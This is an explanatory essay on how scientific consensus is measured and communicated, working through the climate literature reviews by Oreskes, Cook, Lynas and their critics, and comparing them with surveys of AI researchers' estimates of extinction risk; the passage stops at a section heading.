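# Measuring and communicating scientific consensus on climate change and on AI risk

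## What a scientific consensus is and why people measure it

A scientific consensus is agreement on a stated proposition by nearly all the researchers qualified to judge it. It need not be unanimous, and it can turn out to be wrong, but for someone outside a field it is usually the best available guide to what the evidence supports. Climate change is the best-known case in which researchers have tried to measure consensus. Several studies have estimated the share of climate scientists, or of climate research papers, that accept that human activity is warming the planet. The most famous estimate, 97 percent, comes from a 2013 count of papers, and campaigners and politicians have repeated it ever since. Psychologists have also tested whether hearing the number changes what people believe or which policies they support.

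Several groups have also asked AI researchers how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. People who worry about AI quote the answers, sometimes much as climate campaigners quote the 97 percent figure. Whether the two kinds of figure are alike depends on how each is produced.

### Three choices behind any figure

Anyone who measures a consensus has to decide which claim to ask about, whose opinions to count, and how to treat people or papers that state no position. Each decision can change the result substantially.

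The consensus proposition is the exact claim on which researchers measure agreement. Weak claims attract more agreement than strong ones, partly because a strong claim can imply a weaker one. Anyone who thinks that humans cause most of the recent warming must also think that the planet is warming, but someone can accept the warming without thinking that humans cause most of it. High agreement on a weak claim is therefore little evidence of agreement on a stronger, related claim.

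Researchers also have to decide who or what to count. They might survey everyone with a science degree, earth scientists in general, or only people who publish on climate. They might also count papers instead of people, in which case a scientist with fifty papers has fifty times the weight of a scientist with one. The two units are easy to confuse. PERITIA, a European project on public trust in expertise, told readers in 2022 that 99.9 percent of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. But the 99.9 percent is a share of papers, and *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) accordingly attributes its range of 97 to 99.9 percent to the peer-reviewed literature. The share of scientists who agree may well be close to the share of papers, but it has to be measured separately.

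Papers that take no position cause the most trouble in measuring consensus. Many climate papers never mention what causes the warming, because they are about something else, such as glaciers or crop yields. If 29 out of 100 papers endorse human causation, one rejects it and 70 don't mention it, then 97 percent of the papers that take a position endorse it, 29 percent of all the papers endorse it, and 99 percent of all the papers do not reject it. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one could badly misjudge the other two.

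A survey's response rate is the share of invited people who answer. A low rate matters to the extent that the people who answered differ from those who did not. If 20 of 100 invited scientists reply and 18 of them agree with a claim, agreement among respondents is 90 percent, but agreement among all 100 could be anywhere from 18 to 98 percent. The extremes are unlikely, but the survey alone cannot rule them out.

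### Four claims about the climate

People who speak of "the climate consensus" may have any of four propositions in mind, each stronger than the one before:

1. The planet is warming.
2. Humans contribute to the warming.
3. Humans cause most of the warming.
4. The result is dangerous.

Human-caused warming is also called anthropogenic global warming (AGW), a term that could refer to either the second claim or the third. Consensus messages, which tell the public what share of experts agree, are usually just as ambiguous. The message in the 27-country test was that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that "human-caused climate change is happening". Someone could agree with that statement whether they think humans are responsible for a third of the warming or all of it.

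The standard reference for the findings of climate science is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the research. According to Carbon Brief's *The IPCC's sixth assessment report on climate science*, the physical-science volume of the latest assessment runs to around 3,000 pages and cites more than 14,000 papers. It received more than 70,000 comments over three drafts, and the process ended with line-by-line agreement on the short summary for policymakers. The IPCC produces a set of statements, many rated for confidence or likelihood, without polling scientists or calculating what percentage of them agree.

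Lee, Calvin and colleagues give the current wording on human influence in the 2023 *Synthesis Report of the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6)*: "Human activities, principally through emissions of greenhouse gases, have unequivocally caused global warming." They state this as a fact, without the confidence rating they attach to many of their other findings.

The figures beneath that sentence show how much of the warming is human-caused, which the sentence itself leaves out. The planet's surface was 1.06°C warmer in 2010–2019 than in 1850–1900, and the best estimate of the human contribution over the same period is 1.07°C, or all of it. The human share can be slightly above 100 percent because the total combines warming and cooling influences. Greenhouse gases probably added between 1.0 and 2.0°C, while other human influences, mostly the fine particles in air pollution, took away up to 0.8°C.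 The sun and volcanoes account for between minus 0.1 and plus 0.1°C, and the climate's internal variation for between minus 0.2 and plus 0.2°C.

The assessed "likely" range for the human contribution is 0.8 to 1.3°C. Even its lower end is about three quarters of the observed warming, so "humans cause most of it" is, if anything, a cautious summary of the IPCC's position. ("Likely" in IPCC usage means a probability of at least 66 percent, so the range is not a hard limit.)

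Lee and colleagues report widespread adverse impacts on nature and people with high confidence, the second-highest level on their five-level scale. Calling climate change "dangerous" also requires a judgment about how much harm is tolerable, which doesn't come from physics. Expert agreement seems to be a little lower on this claim. The 27-country test cites a survey in which 88 percent of responding IPCC authors called climate change a crisis. I would not read much into the drop from 97 to 88 percent, since the two figures come from different studies that counted different things.

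### Why the public's impression matters

Few people can check a climate attribution study themselves. They can find out what the people who do such studies think, and it is reasonable to rely on that, much as a patient relies on several doctors who reach the same diagnosis. This works only if people know roughly how much the experts agree, so anyone who wants to change public opinion has a reason to try to change what people believe about that agreement.

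Frank Luntz, a pollster who advised the Republican party, explained the strategy in a memo on environmental messaging that Republic Report's *Before Rubio, Before Luntz* (2013) dates to 2002. He wrote that voters believed scientists had reached no consensus on global warming, and that their views would change accordingly if they came to think the science was settled. He therefore advised Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate".

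In Frontline's *Frank Luntz*, from November 2006, an interviewer read the passage back to Luntz, who confirmed that it was his. He said the science had been uncertain when he did the underlying research in the late 1990s, and that he would no longer include the paragraph. He also objected when the interviewer replaced the word "majority" with "consensus": "A majority could be 51 percent of the scientists: Which scientists? Which science?" Whatever his reasons for asking, it is fair to ask which scientists and which science any consensus figure covers.

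Luntz was relying on the theory that beliefs about expert agreement influence beliefs about the climate. Psychologists later developed much the same theory, the gateway belief model, but focused on raising perceived agreement rather than lowering it. Some experimental evidence suggests that lowering it reduces support for policy. *The gateway (mis)belief model* cites work by Aklin and Urpelainen in which people who read that 80 percent of scientists agreed, rather than 98 percent, were less supportive of environmental policies. If that result holds generally, opponents of climate policy could weaken public support by drawing attention to a minority of dissenting scientists, without persuading the public that most scientists were on their side.

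### Perceived consensus and the consensus gap

Perceived consensus is a member of the public's estimate of the percentage of experts who agree. Researchers usually measure it by asking people directly. In *Fighting fire with fire*, a psychology paper on conspiracy theories, participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show what percentage of climate scientists they thought accepted that humans are causing climate change. The average answer was 67 percent. In PERITIA's survey of more than 12,000 people in six European countries, the average was 68 percent.

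The consensus gap is the difference between measured expert agreement and perceived consensus. The European average for perceived consensus is 29 points below a benchmark of 97 percent. The 27-country test found a gap in every country, but it was much smaller, averaging about 12 points and ranging from 8 in the German sample to 21 in the Chinese. According to the paper, these results should not be read as national averages, because the participants were online convenience samples and 68 percent of them had a university degree.

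A gap also means little unless the public and the experts answered the same question. Skeptical Science's *The consensus gap*, a graphic from a climate-education website, compares a public estimate of 55 percent with the experts' 97 percent. The public was asked how many experts see the warming as "a direct consequence of the burning of fossil fuels by humans". The expert studies were about human-caused warming, which includes the effects of clearing forests, so the difference in wording may account for some of the 42-point gap.

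Multiple-choice questions give different results. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) found in April 2026 that 54 percent of Americans said most scientists think global warming is happening, while 25 percent said there was a lot of disagreement. However, "most" can mean 51 percent, and the question covers only whether warming is happening, the weakest of the four claims. When the 2023 round of the same survey asked about human causation, only about one in five Americans knew that nearly all climate scientists agree, according to the National Center for Science Education.

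Experiments that try to close the gap report their results as a standardised effect size, written *d* or *g*. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The slider answers in *Fighting fire with fire* had a standard deviation of about 25 points, so a message that raised the average estimate by 5 points would have an effect size of 0.2, and one that raised it by 12 or 13 points would have an effect size of 0.5.

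### The claim about AI

The claim about AI that invites comparison with climate change is that advanced AI might cause an extinction-level outcome, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. The largest body of evidence on researchers' views of this claim comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals.

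The central climate claim is about what caused the warming that thermometers have already recorded. Scientists can test rival explanations against that record, and they have ruled out the sun and volcanoes this way. The AI claim is a forecast of something that has never happened, and survey respondents usually answer with a probability instead of yes or no.

Surveys often summarise such answers by the median, the middle value when the answers are put in order. Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 80 percent. The median is 5 percent, but the mean is nearly 20 percent because the highest answer pulls it up. All five agree that "AI might cause extinction" if any chance above zero counts, but only two do if the chance must be at least 10 percent, and only one thinks extinction is more likely than not. The wording of the proposition affects measured agreement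 even more here than it does for climate, because "might" leaves readers to decide how high the chance must be.

Perfect agreement would not settle what to tell the public either. If all five had answered 5 percent, they would agree that extinction is "very unlikely" as the IPCC defines the phrase, meaning a probability of up to 10 percent. They could also all agree that a 5 percent chance of extinction is far too high.

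## How literature reviews arrived at 97 percent

Two earlier studies had already put agreement among actively publishing climate scientists at about 97 percent, but the figure became famous through a 2013 study that counted papers instead of asking scientists what they thought. A team of volunteers read abstracts, the summaries at the top of research papers, and sorted them by the view each author expressed about the cause of global warming. A historian had made a smaller count of the same kind in 2004, and a 2021 count reported agreement above 99 percent. All three counts found very few dissenting papers.

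### Oreskes and the 928 abstracts

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, published her count in the journal *Science* in December 2004. The IPCC and several American scientific societies had already endorsed human-caused warming in official statements, and she wanted to know whether those statements played down dissent among working scientists. She searched the Web of Science, a database of peer-reviewed papers, for a single phrase in papers from 1993 to 2003, and analysed 928 abstracts. None of their authors disagreed with the consensus. (The essay gave the search phrase as "climate change". A month later, Science's *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) changed it to "global climate change", which is a much narrower search.)

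*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, a 2007 book chapter by Oreskes, broke the 928 abstracts down by type. About 20 percent explicitly endorsed the consensus, about half dealt with the impacts of climate change, and another 5 percent proposed ways of limiting it. Oreskes treated the last two groups as implicitly accepting the consensus, which brought total endorsement to 75 percent. She treated the remaining quarter, on research methods and the climate of the distant past, as neutral.

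So 55 of the 75 points came from the papers' subjects, and only 20 from what their authors wrote about causes. Oreskes acknowledged that some of the impacts could result from natural variability, and that a researcher could study them without blaming humans. Her main finding doesn't depend on this choice, though, because no author in the sample argued against the consensus on those grounds.

The result depends on the proposition being tested. The 2004 essay quoted the IPCC's judgment that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. The 2007 chapter tested whether any paper refuted the statement that human activities are "at least part of the reason why" the climate is changing. A paper that attributed a third of the warming to humans would contradict the IPCC's judgment without refuting the chapter's statement. Finding no dissent in 928 papers also doesn't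 show that there was none in the whole literature. Oreskes estimated that more than nine thousand other climate papers had appeared over the decade, and she had no doubt that some of their authors dissented.

### Sorting 11,944 abstracts

John Cook, the founder of Skeptical Science, set out to extend Oreskes's count with volunteers from the website. For *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues searched the Web of Science for articles from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and found 12,465 papers.

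A web-based system showed the abstracts to raters in random order, with the title but without the authors, journal or date. Twenty-four volunteers took part, and according to Skeptical Science half of them did 97.4 percent of the rating. Two people independently rated each abstract on a seven-level scale and categorized the paper by type of research. The team excluded 186 papers categorized as not peer-reviewed, 288 categorized as not about the climate and 47 that had no abstract, which left 11,944 for the analysis. The table gives the final counts, from Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*.

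| Level | What the raters looked for | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explicit endorsement, quantified | "Explicitly states that humans are the primary cause of recent global warming" | 64 |
| 2. Explicit endorsement, not quantified | "Explicitly states humans are causing global warming", or refers to it "as a known fact" | 922 |
| 3. Implicit endorsement | "Implies humans are causing global warming" | 2,910 |
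| 4a. No position | No mention of the cause | 7,930 |
| 4b. Uncertain | A statement that the human role is uncertain or undefined | 40 |
| 5. Implicit rejection | A suggestion that human influence is minimal, such as a natural main cause | 54 |
| 6. Explicit rejection, not quantified | An outright denial or playing down of the human role | 15 |
| 7. Explicit rejection, quantified | A statement that humans cause less than half of the warming | 9 |

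Raters initially disagreed on 33 percent of the endorsement ratings. They could then compare their reasons, still anonymously, and change their ratings, which reduced the disagreements to 16 percent. A third person settled those. On balance, this process moved 281 abstracts from the endorsing levels and 32 from the rejecting levels to "no position". According to Cook and colleagues, it raised the final figure only from 96.6 to 97.1 percent. The effect was small because most disagreements were about whether an author had endorsed human causation or taken no position, and few involved a possible rejection.

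*Skeptical Science Study Finds 97% Consensus on Human-Caused Global Warming* (dana1981 and Cook, 2013) explains that the raters also put an abstract under "no position" if it had no language about the cause of warming, even if its author took continued warming for granted. The effect is clear in the papers that Oreskes had covered. Cook's team had 894 abstracts for her years and search phrase, which must be nearly the same set. They counted 28 percent as endorsing the consensus, while she had counted 75 percent. Like her, they found no rejections.

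Schulte found more dissent in a 2008 count of 539 abstracts from 2004 to early 2007. He put 45 percent in favour and 6 percent against, which is 88 percent agreement among those with a position. Cook's team got 97 percent for the same search phrase and almost the same period. The team's strict rule may explain why Schulte counted more papers on both sides, but it hardly explains why he found six explicit rejections and the team found none.

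### The claim behind each level

Level 1 supports the claim that humans cause most of the warming, while level 2 supports only the weaker claim that humans contribute to it. The sample sentence given to raters for level 2 mentions emissions that "contribute to global climate change", which an author could write while believing that most of the warming is natural. Level 3 is weaker evidence still, because the raters had to infer the author's view. Their sample was a remark that storing carbon in soil is important for mitigating climate change, which implies that carbon emissions warm the planet but doesn't indicate by how much.

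Cook and colleagues wrote in their introduction that they wanted to measure agreement that human activity is very likely causing *most* of the current warming. Only 64 of the 3,896 abstracts they counted as endorsements clearly express that view, and about three quarters of the 3,896 are implicit endorsements.

Grouping the three levels is reasonable for abstracts that discussed the size of the human role, because raters put any that played it down in levels 5 to 7. But they would have put an abstract that simply mentioned that emissions contribute to warming in level 2, whatever share its author had in mind. The safest reading of the combined figure is therefore that humans are contributing to global warming, with a smaller body of evidence on whether they cause most of it.

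### From the counts to the percentage

The 40 "uncertain" abstracts come from a step that the team added at the end. After the rating, they had 7,970 abstracts at level 4, and they reread a random 1,000 of these to separate authors who had not mentioned the cause of warming from those who had called it unresolved. *24 Critical Errors in Tol (2014)* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014) describes the 40 as an estimate. Five such abstracts in the 1,000 would scale up to about 40 in the 7,970.

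Levels 1 to 3 add up to 64 + 922 + 2,910 = 3,896 endorsements. Adding the 78 rejections and the 40 uncertain abstracts gives 4,014 abstracts with a position. The headline figure is the share of these that were endorsements, 3,896 divided by 4,014, or 97.1 percent.

The same counts support several other percentages:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsements among abstracts with a position (the headline) | 3,896 / 4,014 | 97.1% |
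| The headline without the uncertain abstracts | 3,896 / 3,974 | 98.0% |
| Endorsements among all abstracts | 3,896 / 11,944 | 32.6% |
| All abstracts except rejections | 11,866 / 11,944 | 99.3% |
| Explicit endorsements among explicit endorsements and rejections | 986 / 1,010 | 97.6% |
| Explicit endorsements, with the uncertain abstracts in the total | 986 / 1,050 | 93.9% |
| "Primary cause" among abstracts that quantify the human share | 64 / 73 | 87.7% |

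Counting the 40 uncertain abstracts lowers the headline figure by nearly a percentage point. Without them, the final counts give 98.0 percent, close to the 98.2 percent that Cook and colleagues reported in a conference poster before the split of level 4. If ten of the 1,000 reread abstracts had been uncertain instead of five, the headline figure would be 96.1 percent. The uncertain abstracts have a larger effect on the level of agreement among explicit statements. That level is 97.6 percent only if one excludes these abstracts, although by definition they state their uncertainty explicitly.

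The 32.6 percent figure is a poor measure of agreement, because it treats a paper about measuring the thickness of polar ice as a failure to endorse. It does show how much of the literature is silent. (Legates and colleagues later reached 0.3 percent by accepting only quantified endorsements and dividing by all the abstracts.)

The 87.7 percent figure comes closest to measuring agreement that humans cause most of the warming, but it rests on 73 abstracts out of nearly 12,000. Skeptical Science's *The Cook et al. (2013) 97% consensus result is robust* gives slightly different counts, 65 of 75, or about 87 percent. The sample probably also overrepresents papers that reject the claim, because someone who concludes that humans cause only a small part of the warming has a surprising result to report in the abstract, while someone who accepts the IPCC's estimate has little reason to repeat it there.

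Over the 21 years, the share of abstracts with no position rose by almost a percentage point a year, while agreement among the rest rose slowly to about 98 percent. Oreskes had argued in her 2007 chapter that experts stop repeating what they all accept, and the rise in abstracts with no position fits her argument. That rise could also have happened because research was moving towards impacts and other subjects where the cause of warming seldom comes up.

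### Authors' ratings of their own papers

Authors may express a view in the body of a paper that they leave out of the abstract. Cook's team therefore emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers, in full, on the same scale. Fourteen percent replied. After the usual exclusions, the team had ratings of 2,142 papers by 1,189 authors: 1,342 endorsements, 761 papers with no position and 39 rejections. Endorsements made up 97.2 percent of the 1,381 papers with a position, and 35.5 percent of all the papers had none. (The figure of 2,412 self-rated papers, which is also in print, is almost certainly a slip that swaps two digits, since the three counts add up to 2,142.)

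The close match between 97.1 and 97.2 percent is partly a coincidence, because the two figures cover different sets of papers. For the 2,142 papers that authors rated themselves, the volunteers had found 791 endorsements and 12 rejections in the abstracts, or 98.5 percent agreement. When the authors rated the full papers, endorsements rose by 70 percent and rejections more than tripled. Skeptical Science explained that ratings of abstracts and full papers measure different things, so they needn't match.

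Still, the authors' ratings of their own papers strengthen the main result. Among papers whose abstracts took no position, authors rated more than half as endorsing human causation in the full paper. Cook and colleagues calculated that, if the self-rated papers are representative, about 7,600 of the 11,944 papers take a position and 96.7 percent of those endorse the consensus. The self-ratings also provide better evidence on whether humans cause most of the warming. Authors placed 237 papers at level 1 or level 7, and 228 of those (96 percent) were at level 1.

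The weakness of the self-ratings is the response rate, since nobody knows how the 86 percent of invited authors who did not reply would have rated their work. Some who did reply were rating papers up to two decades old, and may have read their current views into them.

### The count above 99 percent

In *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) applied Cook's scale to papers published from 2012 to November 2020. They added "climate change" to Cook's two search phrases and found 88,125 papers. The wider search would have given Cook's team 30,627 papers for 1991 to 2011. They drew 3,000 papers at random, rated the abstracts, and set aside 282 that were not about the climate. Of the remaining 2,718 papers, 845 endorsed human causation, 1,869 took no position and 4 were sceptical.

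They reported a consensus of 99.53 percent (845 / 849; 95 percent confidence interval 98.80 to 99.87) when they excluded papers that stated no position, as Cook's team had done. When they counted those papers as part of the consensus, the figure was 99.85 percent (1 − 4 / 2,718; 95 percent confidence interval 99.62 to 99.96).

Lynas and colleagues prefer the higher figure, 99.85 percent, and, like James Powell before them, define consensus as the absence of objection. Most of the papers on impacts in their sample did not mention the cause of climate change, and they think it very unlikely that sceptics would repeatedly publish studies of its effects without ever questioning the cause. They also point out that implicit endorsement is a subjective category and that clear rejection is easier to recognise. Both points are fair, but the figure is strictly the share of papers whose abstracts do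 not dispute human causation, and it is generous to call that "agreement".

A fair comparison with Cook's result has to treat papers that state no position the same way in both reviews. Agreement rose from 97.1 to 99.5 percent without those papers and from 99.3 to 99.9 percent with them. Published dissent seems to have become rarer, although the later figure is based on four dissenting papers, and the two reviews used different search phrases and raters.

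As before, few abstracts address the strongest claim. Lynas and colleagues describe their result as agreement on the "principal role" of human greenhouse gas emissions, but only 20 of the 2,718 abstracts quantify the human share, with 19 supporting the claim and one rejecting it. They also counted any mention of future emissions scenarios as an explicit endorsement, so their count of explicit endorsements is hard to compare with Cook's.

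Because a random sample catches few papers of a rare kind, Lynas and colleagues also searched for sceptical papers directly. An algorithm compared the titles, author names and abstracts of the papers that Cook's team had rated as sceptical with those of the endorsing papers, and ranked words by how well they predicted scepticism. The team took the top 150, removed words such as "walk" that seemed to be there by chance, and kept words such as "cosmic" and "rays". They used the remaining words to score all 88,125 papers, then read the 1,000 abstracts with the highest scores. Twenty-eight were sceptical, including 16 of the top 100. Recurring themes in the sceptical papers were cosmic rays, the sun and natural fluctuations.

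One of the 28 was already in the random sample, so the two searches found 31 sceptical papers in total. Agreement across the full set of 88,125 papers is therefore at most about 99.97 percent. It is probably lower, because the keyword search found only one of the four sceptical papers in the random sample of 3,000, and four in 3,000 would imply nearly 120 in the full set.

A language model could now rate all 88,125 abstracts, but no new consensus count, by model or by hand, seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The nearest research covers other tasks. *Testing the utility of GPT for title and abstract screening* (2025) examined the selection of papers for environmental reviews, but tried only one review and one prompt. *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025) had models sort climate statements into four IPCC confidence levels, and the best model was right 51 percent of the time. Newer models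 have since replaced those, and recognising whether an author attributes warming to humans is a different task. Anyone who tried a new count could check the model against the ratings that Cook's team published, which include scientists' ratings of their own papers.

### From papers to beliefs

These counts are good evidence that researchers hardly ever dispute human causation in peer-reviewed papers. In the random sample of Lynas and colleagues, most of the endorsements came from neighbouring fields, with 632 of the 845 endorsing abstracts about impacts or mitigation. But agreement was also high in the papers on methods, basic climate science and past climates, where a researcher is more likely to examine causes. These included 212 endorsements and 4 rejections, or 98 percent agreement. Skeptical Science likewise reports agreement of 97 percent or more among authors in each of Cook's main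 research categories.

The literature could understate dissent if sceptics have trouble publishing it. The astrophysicist Nir Shaviv complained that Cook's team had wrongly counted him among the 97 percent. He accepted that they had classified his abstracts correctly but said, "I couldn't write these things more explicitly in the paper because of the refereeing". Skeptical Science replied that he and every other author had the chance to rate their own papers. That answers the complaint only for authors who knew about the survey and responded.

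Silence is hard to interpret in individual cases. Roy Spencer, a sceptic who told the US Congress that he belonged to the 97 percent, had five papers in Cook's sample. The raters put four of them in "no position" and one in "implicit rejection". Under the broader definition that Lynas and colleagues prefer, four of the five would count towards the consensus. Such cases seem to be rare. Authors' ratings of their own papers imply that only 16 to 28 of the 1,339 papers with silent or undecided abstracts (about 1 to 2 percent) rejected human causation in the full text. But these ratings cover only the views that authors put in their papers, so a sceptic who wrote a purely technical paper would correctly rate it as having no position.

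Counting authors instead of papers does not solve the problem. Cook's team found that 98.4 percent of authors whose abstracts took a position had endorsed human causation. This is higher than the share for papers because endorsing papers had 3.4 authors on average and rejecting papers had 2.0. Counting this way assumes that every co-author agrees with every sentence, and it leaves out the 65 percent of authors whose abstracts took no position.

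Many of the endorsements are also not independent judgments. A soil scientist who writes that storing carbon helps to mitigate climate change has probably accepted the conclusions of the IPCC, or of colleagues who study the warming, about its cause. That statement is some evidence that the soil scientist trusts them, but it is almost no additional evidence that they are right.

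## Disputes over the 97 percent count

Critics have called the 2013 count both too high and too low. Skeptical Science's *Is the climate consensus 97%, 99.9%, or is plate tectonics a hoax?* compared estimates of expert agreement of less than 1 percent, 97 percent and 99.99 percent, all in circulation by 2017. Lamar Smith, a Republican congressman, had argued for the lowest figure at a hearing and complained that Cook's team had considered only "a small sample of a small sample" of climate studies.

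Nearly all the gap between these figures comes from how each critic treated papers that don't mention the cause of warming. Other objections, most of them from the economist Richard Tol, concern the quality of the ratings and the relevance of the papers.

### Silent papers

Legates, Soon and colleagues (2015, first published online in 2013), in *Climate Consensus and ‘Misinformation’*, counted only abstracts that supported the claim in the introduction to Cook's paper that humans are very likely causing most of the current warming. Cook's volunteers had placed 64 abstracts at level 1, the only level that clearly expresses this view. Legates and colleagues reread those 64, rejected 23, and divided the remaining 41 by all 11,944 abstracts to get 0.3 percent.

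One of the four authors, Christopher Monckton, a British climate sceptic, defended the method by arguing that nobody should assume scientists believe "what they have neither said nor written". But in *The 0.3% “Consensus”* he also conceded that more than 0.3 percent of climate scientists may hold the view, so the figure is not an estimate of how many scientists agree. The opposite view has even less support under the same rule, since only nine abstracts, or 0.08 percent of the total, explicitly put the human share below half. Even if all nine ratings are right, the 41 abstracts that remained after the rereading are 82 percent of those that quantify the human share.

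James Powell, a science writer, counted only explicit rejections and treated every other paper as agreeing. Across five reviews of papers from 1991 to 2015, three of them his own, he found 31 rejections in 54,195 articles, which he reported as a consensus of 99.94 percent. He argued that scientists with evidence against a theory will say so, while those who accept it have no reason to mention it. As an example, he pointed to James Hansen, one of the best-known advocates of action on climate change. Cook's volunteers had rated Hansen's papers at four different levels, including six under "no position", although his opinion about the cause of warming clearly did not change from paper to paper.

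Powell (2012) had already compared human-caused warming to plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface is made of moving plates, which geologists no longer dispute. He later found that none of 500 recent articles on plate tectonics endorsed or rejected the theory. Applying Cook's method to those articles would mean dividing zero by zero, so Powell concluded that something must be wrong with the method.

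Andy Skuce reported on Skeptical Science in 2017 that Cook's team had tried the comparison with plate tectonics themselves. They read 331 abstracts from two general geology journals and counted any uncritical mention of a key element of the theory, such as sea-floor spreading, as an implicit endorsement. They found 95 implicit endorsements, 236 abstracts with no position, no explicit endorsements, and no rejections of any kind. The table applies each rule to both subjects.

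| Rule | How it treats silent papers | Climate | Plate tectonics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legates: explicit endorsements divided by all abstracts | As failures to endorse | 0.3% | 0% |
| Cook: all endorsements divided by abstracts with a position | Leaves them out | 97.1% | 100% |
| Powell: everything except explicit rejections | As agreement | 99.9% | 100% |

This comparison is a strong argument against the 0.3 percent figure, because a rule that shows no agreement among geologists about plate tectonics can't be a good test of consensus. Skeptical Science made the same point about evolution, which would also come out below 1 percent under the same rule. But the comparison doesn't help in choosing between Cook's and Powell's rules, which give the same answer whenever a field has no dissenters.

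A few climate papers do reject human causation. Powell's rule leaves out the 54 implicit rejections in Cook's sample, more than twice as many as the 24 explicit ones. When authors rated their own full papers, they classified 1.8 percent as rejecting human causation. Skuce pointed out that Powell's reasoning is also somewhat circular, because Powell had to assume near-universal agreement to count papers that state no position as agreeing.

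Most authors who stated no position on human causation probably do accept it, and Skuce agreed, but it is a mistake to report that inference as a count. The headline of *About that consensus on global warming*, a 2014 post on Scientific American's former blog network, stated that 9,136 authors agreed and one disagreed. But Powell had counted one author who explicitly rejected human causation and 9,136 who did not.

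### Errors in the ratings

Tol, a climate economist at the University of Sussex, is the most persistent academic critic of the count, but he accepts the consensus. He has said that it is "of course in the high nineties", according to Skeptical Science's *Scientists Respond To Tol’s Misrepresentation Of Their Consensus Research*. He argues that Cook's team failed to demonstrate it.

Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, estimated how many of the final ratings were wrong. The raters had initially disagreed about 33 percent of the abstracts. If errors are random, this implies that each rating had an 18.5 percent chance of being wrong. In about 0.6 percent of cases, both raters would make the same mistake and nobody would notice. Tol assumed that the people who resolved the disagreements were also wrong 18.5 percent of the time, which adds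 6.1 percent of all abstracts (0.33 × 0.185). The total is 6.7 percent, or about 800 abstracts.

When the raters settled their disagreements, they had, on balance, moved abstracts from endorsement to "no position", which is towards the rejecting end of the seven-level scale. Tol assumed that the remaining errors needed the same kind of correction at every level. This would move some endorsing abstracts to "no position", but it would also move some "no position" abstracts to rejection. With this correction, agreement fell from 98 to 91 percent.

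Cook and colleagues calculated that an error rate of 6.7 percent would mean about 530 of the 7,970 abstracts rated level 4 (no position) were misclassified. Tol's method changed 45 percent of these to endorsements and 55 percent to rejections. This added 293 rejections and, with a few from other levels, raised the total number of rejections from 78 to 379. Tol did not identify any of the additional rejection papers.

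In the actual reconciliation, 98 percent of the silent abstracts that the raters moved became endorsements and 2 percent became rejections. When Cook and colleagues applied this pattern to the same 6.7 percent error rate, they got 97.2 percent agreement, slightly above the original figure.

The reply seems decisive on this point, and authors' ratings of their own papers support it. Tol's correction implies that nearly 4 percent of the silent abstracts really reject human causation. When authors rated their own papers with silent abstracts, they classed only 1 to 2 percent as rejecting it, even though they were judging the full text, which has far more room for dissent.

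Tol's estimate of the error rate is more plausible than his correction, and it is a good reason not to treat the 97.1 percent figure as accurate to a tenth of a percent. The figure is much more sensitive to missed rejections than to missed endorsements. Another 44 rejections would lower it to 96 percent, while another 44 endorsements would barely change it.

### Papers about something else

Tol also objected that most of the papers were irrelevant. The effects of a warmer climate are the same whatever caused the warming, so studying those effects provides no evidence about the cause. A paper on carbon taxes presupposes human influence, but its author is an expert on taxes. Tol thought that raters should have classified all such papers as neutral or left them out.

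He also suspected that the irrelevant papers inflated the result. Researchers who doubt that humans are warming the planet are unlikely to build a career on climate policy, and authors routinely repeat the accepted view on matters outside their own research. His breakdown of Cook's data shows a clear difference between subjects:

| Subject of paper | Endorsements | Rejections | Agreement | Agreement, explicit statements only |
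|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impacts and mitigation | 3,147 | 20 | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Methods and past climates | 749 | 58 | 92.8% | 94.4% |

About four fifths of the endorsements come from papers on impacts and mitigation, while about three quarters of the rejections come from papers on methods and past climates.

Cook and colleagues replied that people who study impacts or mitigation generally do so because they accept human-caused warming, and that reading each abstract is more precise than applying a blanket rule. Both claims are reasonable, but neither answers the objection. Tol did not dispute that these researchers accept human causation, but he argued that their acceptance adds little to the evidence, and described it as a vote of confidence in the smaller group who study causes. This is his strongest criticism, and it makes the 93 percent figure a better guide than the 97 percent figure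 to what specialists think.

This still doesn't show that specialists are seriously divided. A paper arguing that the sun caused the warming is about causes, so sceptical papers will be concentrated in the categories that include research on causes. Those categories also contain much other research, and nobody has published a separate count of papers that test what caused the warming. Tol himself wrote in a blog comment, which Cook and colleagues quoted in reply to him, that such papers almost unanimously find that humans played the dominant role. In the later sample by Lynas and colleagues, agreement in the comparable categories was 98 percent.

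Tol also claimed that up to 10 percent of papers "explicitly disagree" with human causation. To get that number, he assumed that raters had misjudged papers on methods and past climates as often as he thought they had misjudged papers on impacts and mitigation. This assumption lowered agreement from 92.8 to 89.9 percent. But 45 of the 58 rejections in this group are implicit, so "explicitly" is wrong. His own corrected figure for explicit statements is 93.8 percent, which leaves about 6 percent in disagreement.

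Cook's team also reported that agreement grew over the 21 years, but Tol found no significant rise within either group of subjects. He argued that the overall rise came from a growing share of papers on impacts and mitigation, where agreement was always higher. Cook and colleagues answered that agreement rose in the first quarter of the period, before the mix of papers changed halfway through. They also expected research to move on to impacts once the cause was settled. Either way, the rise was small, and the case for a consensus doesn't depend on it.

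### The sample, the raters and the missing data

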